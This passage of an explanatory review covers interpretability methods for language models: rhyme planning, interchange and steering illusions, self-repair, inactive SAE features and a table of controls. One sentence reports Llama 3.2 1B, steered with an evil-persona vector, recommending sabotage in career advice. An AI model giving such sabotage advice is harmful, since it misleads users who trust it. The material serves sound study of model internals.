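In the graph, the sound of "it" activates features for rhymes, which activate the features for the two candidate words. The "rabbit" features also help produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons. This suggests that the model chooses earlier words partly to prepare for the last one.

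When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". This matched a specific prediction from the graph, which had shown "habit" as the other candidate. The edit changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the last word.

They also tried to replace the planned word with "green", a word from another poem. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", added one for "green", and repeated this edit at different tokens. The edit affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. If the feature worked simply by making "green" a more likely next word, an edit closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

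Lindsey and colleagues tested such replacements on a random sample of 25 poems by adding the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally ended the next line with "night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is a high rate for an edit made before the line begins, and the random sample makes it more informative than a few chosen examples. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edit overrode the rhyme the model would normally have followed. The replacements show that a feature at the line break can determine which word ends the line. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence of how the model normally writes a couplet, because "habit" still rhymes and the model was already representing it.

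The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for the planned words in the other half, or the model may not always plan ahead.

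## How a successful or failed intervention can mislead

Exchanging a feature's value between matched prompts can mislead, even though it seems safer than steering because both values occur without any intervention. An ordinary value along one direction can still put the model's whole state somewhere that no ordinary input would, and the output may then change through a part of the state that normally plays no role. Conversely, removing a feature may have no visible effect even when the model uses it.

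### An exchange that creates its own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a false positive that can arise with ordinary values. Suppose the model's state at some point is a pair of numbers, (u, d), where u is 1 when a concept is present in the prompt and −1 when it is absent, and d is 0 on every natural input. The output depends only on d, so the model does not use the concept at this point.

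A researcher now exchanges the state's value along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, copying it from a prompt with the concept into one without it. This value is 1/√2 for the state (1, 0) and −1/√2 for (−1, 0). The exchange adds the difference between the two values, multiplied by v:

$$(-1,\,0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right)\tfrac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt 2} = (0,\,1)$$

The intervention changes d from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the model had already been using the concept. The new value along v, 1/√2, is ordinary, but no natural input gives u = 0 or d = 1.

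The exchange changes the output only because v combines two unrelated directions. The value of u differs between the prompts, so the exchange moves the state, and d affects the output. Exchanging u alone would change a number that the output doesn't depend on, and exchanging d alone would replace 0 with 0. Copying the whole state wouldn't change the output either, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same output. Copying the whole state is therefore a useful check, because the whole state contains everything that the direction contains.

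Makelov and colleagues call a direction like u disconnected and one like d dormant. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and the layer's second matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons therefore have no effect on anything later in the model, though they may still correlate with concepts in the prompt.

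### The experiment in GPT-2

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues used the same task as Munigety. GPT-2 small reads a sentence that mentions John twice and Mary once, and should continue it with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

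Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent. The direction is optimised only so that exchanging its value changes the answer in the desired way, so it can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. They trained one direction in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, and tested both on names, places and sentence templates left out of training.

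Each test copied a value from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' logits disappeared on average, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that copying the value reversed the model's preference on average.

| What they exchanged | MLP: gap removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: gap removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
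|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-number example. Exchanging the learned direction removed nearly half of the gap, but exchanging all 3,072 activations slightly increased it. Most of the effect also disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction, which has no path to the output. In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction, the whole state and the direction without its disconnected part all had large effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted those that don't affect the three main heads that choose the name.)

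They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect on the answer. Random matrices contain no learned information about names, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the layer does.

A second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Exchanging a learned direction in an MLP layer could make it name the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower, and the effect again depended on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues showed that such exchanges are closely related to ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights. This helps explain why ROME works even in layers where, according to earlier work, the fact is not stored. A successful edit to a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer supplied the original answer.

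SAE features have some protection against this problem. In the two-number example, training discourages an SAE from learning a direction that includes d, because d is always zero and including it would make the reconstruction worse. But researchers often try many features and keep the ones with the strongest effects on the output, as in the search for persona features in GPT-4o. This brings back part of the risk, because features are selected for the size of their effects, regardless of how those effects arise.

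### The reply from the developers of the method

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions. They mainly argue that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that the model uses.

Wu and colleagues take an example from Makelov and colleagues' paper. A tiny network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and the third number carries it. If x is 1 and we copy in the third number from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 5. But the third direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, which doesn't affect the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues exchange only this remainder, the output rises only to 1.8. Most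 of the effect has gone, so the right direction seems to fail the test.

This result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder has a length of about 0.45, while an exchange along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, and that this would make the direction look worse, but by this arithmetic it makes the direction look better.

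Even after rescaling, the test can't tell good directions from bad ones in this network. The output depends on only one direction, so a direction that combines the disconnected first number with the dormant second one also gives 5 once rescaled. The example doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions in the MLP affect later layers.

Wu and colleagues' general point about geometry is stronger. The directions along which a model's states naturally vary need not be at right angles to the disconnected ones, so a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction between the suspicious and faithful directions is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the hidden activations makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different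 components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, which they consider a poor way to explain a model whose components do different work.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the exchange changed 70% of answers when made in the residual stream but only 4% when made in the MLP, similar to what Makelov and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues take the 4% to mean that the search found nothing in the MLP. They add that the logit gap can shrink by half without any real change, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair, but the gap in this task averages 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. The MLP exchange removes 46.7% of that gap, which leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so it does affect the model even though it rarely changes the answer.

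Their criticism of the second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, the search may simply find a way to make the model output the desired city. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness because its test sentences were new.

The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on whether a model's own computation uses a direction. If the MLP in layer 8 normally passed information about which name came first to later heads, exchanging its entire state should have had an effect. The remaining possibility is that the layer contains two signals that cancel each other out, which can be detected only by exchanging one without the other. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they doubt that strong signals often cancel so exactly. They advise searching in the residual stream instead,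 since everything passed on at a token's position has to go through it.

### States that no prompt produces

No natural input gives the state (0, 1) in the two-number example. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that the same is true of nearly every steered state in a real model. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At any layer, those prompts produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space. Steering moves a state away from its point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero.

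To prove this, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and another prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. If the model's activation functions are smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for weights that random initialisation has zero probability of producing. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give a nonzero distance, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that training preserves the result. The theorems cover steering vectors that are random or are differences between average states. Even if someone designs a vector to reach another prompt's state at one token, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

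The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The SipIt algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unedited states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt in all three models. The search assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, and the experiments used only ten prompts for each type of steering vector.

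When Mishra and colleagues settled for the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. For example, when Llama 3.2 1B was steered with a vector for an evil persona, it answered a question about career advice by recommending sabotage. The nearest prompt was the same question, and without steering the model answered it with ordinary advice about setting goals.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it is less damaging to steering research than it sounds. Adding a steering vector a million times shorter would also produce a state that matches no prompt's, but it would hardly affect the output. The same counting argument implies that exchanging a few features between two prompts will usually create a state that no prompt produces, yet Che and Li's exchange of verb-agreement features reproduced about 95% of the natural difference in behaviour. The important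 question is how far an edited state is from natural ones in the directions that affect later layers, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

Their result rules out the common inference that if steering makes a model behave in a certain way, some prompt would lead to the same behaviour by the same internal route.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

A dormant part of a model can also hide a real effect by becoming active only after the main component is removed, which researchers call self-repair. The second temperature sensor in the heating example, by contrast, was active all along.

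Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A later head, B, normally adds nothing, but it adds 2 when A's contribution is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit by only 1, a third of what A normally contributes.

According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that ablating a component of a large language model can activate later components that are ordinarily dormant. The ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant. Kevin Wang and colleagues had also found backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names.

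Researchers can detect self-repair by removing A while holding B at its value from the unedited run. In the example, the logit then falls by the full 3. This measures A's direct contribution, whereas the fall of 1 measures how much worse the model does without A.

Ablation can also have a weak effect without self-repair. Munigety removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 small with little effect on its answers, but those features explain only 31% of the variance in the model's state, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Much of the information about names may therefore have survived in the other features, in which case no later component needed to compensate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether later components behave differently after the ablation.

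Removing suspected backups together with the main feature is a more direct test, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen features form 105 pairs and more than 32,000 subsets. Large ablations also damage the model more, so they need to be compared with ablations of equally large sets of other features.

### Perfectly matched features that are never active

An ablation can also fail because the feature was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this in a small artificial model whose true features are known. The model has to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and then reconstruct them. It represents 22 well and drops the 10 least important.

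Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers. For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, and counted the true feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal ignored the sign, so an exactly opposite direction also counted as a perfect match. Bal then presented each true feature on its own, set the matching SAE feature to zero and checked whether the model's output changed.

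A good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching SAE features were never active in 500 samples that contained the true feature, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. A poor SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matching SAE features were also never active in such samples. Ablating these SAE features did nothing because they were already at zero.

The paper's abstract reports a much higher rate, with up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE having no causal effect. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 matches were never active. But Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a similarity above 0.90, so most of them were not recovered features by the paper's standard. The rates from the later run, 2 of 22 and 3 of 18, are the ones to use.

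All five cases in the later run occurred because the artificial model had given two features opposite directions to save space, and the SAE learned one direction for both. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) to the state, feature B adds (−1, 0), and the SAE's direction is (1, 0). The encoder computes 1 when A is present and −1 when B is present, but the SAE turns the −1 into zero because activations can't be negative. The SAE feature is therefore never active when B is present, even though its direction matches B's perfectly except for the sign.

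Steering still works in these cases. Setting one of the SAE features to a negative value raised the output for its inactive partner by 310 times the average effect on other features. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that the direction is unrelated to this partner, even though steering along it has an almost perfectly specific effect. Bal nearly missed this because the first version of the steering test always pushed in the positive direction, and it measured an effect of exactly zero on an example where the match had the opposite sign.

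These failures depend heavily on the decision to ignore the sign. A stricter rule would have counted the five features as missing from the SAE, not as recovered. In language models, people usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, so they would be unlikely to name it after a concept that never activates it.

Setting an SAE feature to zero removes only its positive activity, while removing the whole direction from the model's state also removes whatever the model represents on the negative side of that direction. This is one possible reason why deleting the unknown-entity direction from a model's weights reduced refusals while exchanging the feature's values at one token had little effect, but nobody has tested it.

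Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was never active, so there were too few matches to estimate a rate.

### Which feature, and under which label

Even if an intervention passes all of these checks, it may be unclear whether the model uses this particular feature and whether the label describes the feature correctly.

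Part of the difficulty is that an SAE's training objective can have several good solutions. Joshi and colleagues point out that low reconstruction error and sparse activations don't guarantee that an SAE has found the variables the model uses. Suppose a model adds one vector for French and another for legal language, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE could describe a French contract with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single "French legal text" feature with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. Both descriptions are exact, but the usual penalty on total activation favours the single feature, even if later layers use French and legal language separately.

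Steering with the combined feature would probably make the model write French legal text. This result would match the feature's label and would not be due to chance, but it wouldn't show that the model has a variable for French legal text.

If several solutions are about equally good, which one an SAE reaches may depend on the random numbers that start its training. In Bal's artificial model, the well-designed type of SAE recovered all 22 features with each of three random seeds. The poor type recovered an average of only 11% across three seeds, but it recovered 18 of the 22 (82%) when Bal later retrained it with settings meant to make the run exactly repeatable. Bal attributes the change to training having reached different weights. Drawing conclusions from one training run of a poor SAE is therefore risky. Results may be even harder to judge in a real language model, because nobody knows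 how many features an SAE should find.

Steering can also mislead when features overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units along one also moves the state by 6 units along the other. Steering with the first could then succeed only because later layers respond to the second. Comparison with random directions won't reveal this, because a random direction hardly overlaps with either. Researchers would have to steer with the second direction too, or remove the overlap from the first and repeat the test. Joshi and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2026), who reduced such interference by penalising overlap during training.

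A direction can also match too many concepts. In Bal's test on GPT-2, one SAE feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, at similarities from 0.30 to 0.70. The feature might respond to something these subjects share, or the directions built from the prompts might all contain the same component, unrelated to any subject. Either way, if steering with this feature produced more text about law, that would be a poor reason to call it a law feature.

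Evidence for a feature's label can also apply to more prompts than evidence for its causal effect. Munigety tested the name features with unfamiliar content words, names left out of training and reworded sentences. The features kept responding to their names, but their effects on the output became much weaker. The most important attention head for the task, though, was almost as effective on reworded sentences as on the original ones.

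### What a causal claim has to specify

Exchange and steering experiments belong to the middle rung of the causal ladder, which concerns the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues place the claim that a feature was necessary for a particular answer on the top rung. They treat the claim that the feature is *the* mechanism as separate, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

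Counterfactuals, the highest rung, are easier to test in language models than in most sciences. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a feature. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed. In the self-repair example, removing head A lowers the right answer's logit by 1 if head B can change in response, and by 3 if B is held fixed. A claim that A was necessary is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies whether B was held fixed.

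Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. This result partly reflects how they classified common words. For instance, they say "encodes" can suggest a claim on the highest rung, but accept that it may just be a convention of the field. The study is therefore better evidence of loose language than of false results. They recommend that researchers state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence.

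### Controls for each kind of error

No single control covers all these errors, so the table pairs each with the checks that address it.

| Possible error | Control | Result that supports the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| The edit activates a dormant direction | Exchange the whole state at the same place, and remove the disconnected part of the direction | Both edits still change the output |
| A search would find an effective direction anywhere | Repeat the search after randomising the layer's weights | The trained layer gives a much stronger effect |
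| Any edit of this size would work | Use random directions of the same length, and random features with similar activity | These have much smaller effects |
| The effect needs extreme values | Set the feature to values from ordinary prompts | The effect remains |
| A backup hides the effect of removal | Remove likely backups too, or hold later components at their normal values | The effect of removal grows |
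| The feature was inactive, or has the opposite sign | Check its activity on the test prompts, and steer in both directions | The feature is active, and the two directions have opposite effects |
| A neighbouring feature is responsible | Steer with the neighbour, and remove the overlap | The effect belongs mainly to the original feature |
| The feature is an accident of one SAE | Train SAEs with other random seeds and repeat the experiment | A similar feature appears and has the same effect |
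| The result applies only to the chosen examples | Fix the feature and strength in advance, then test new words and sentence forms | The effect remains on the new prompts |

Some of these controls take very little compute. Checking whether a feature is active takes one run of the encoder on the test prompts, and it would have revealed all five inactive matches in Bal's later run. Training new SAEs for a large model takes far more compute.

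An intervention that passes one control may still fail another. The exchange in the two-number example used an ordinary value and still produced a false positive. Copying the whole state would have exposed that error, but it could also produce a false negative if another signal in the layer cancels the real one.

Che and Li's verb-agreement experiment is one of the few to combine several of these controls, using ordinary values, random sets of features and new nouns. But all its agreement features came from SAEs that Marks and colleagues had already trained, so it doesn't show whether SAEs trained from other seeds would produce a set that works as well.
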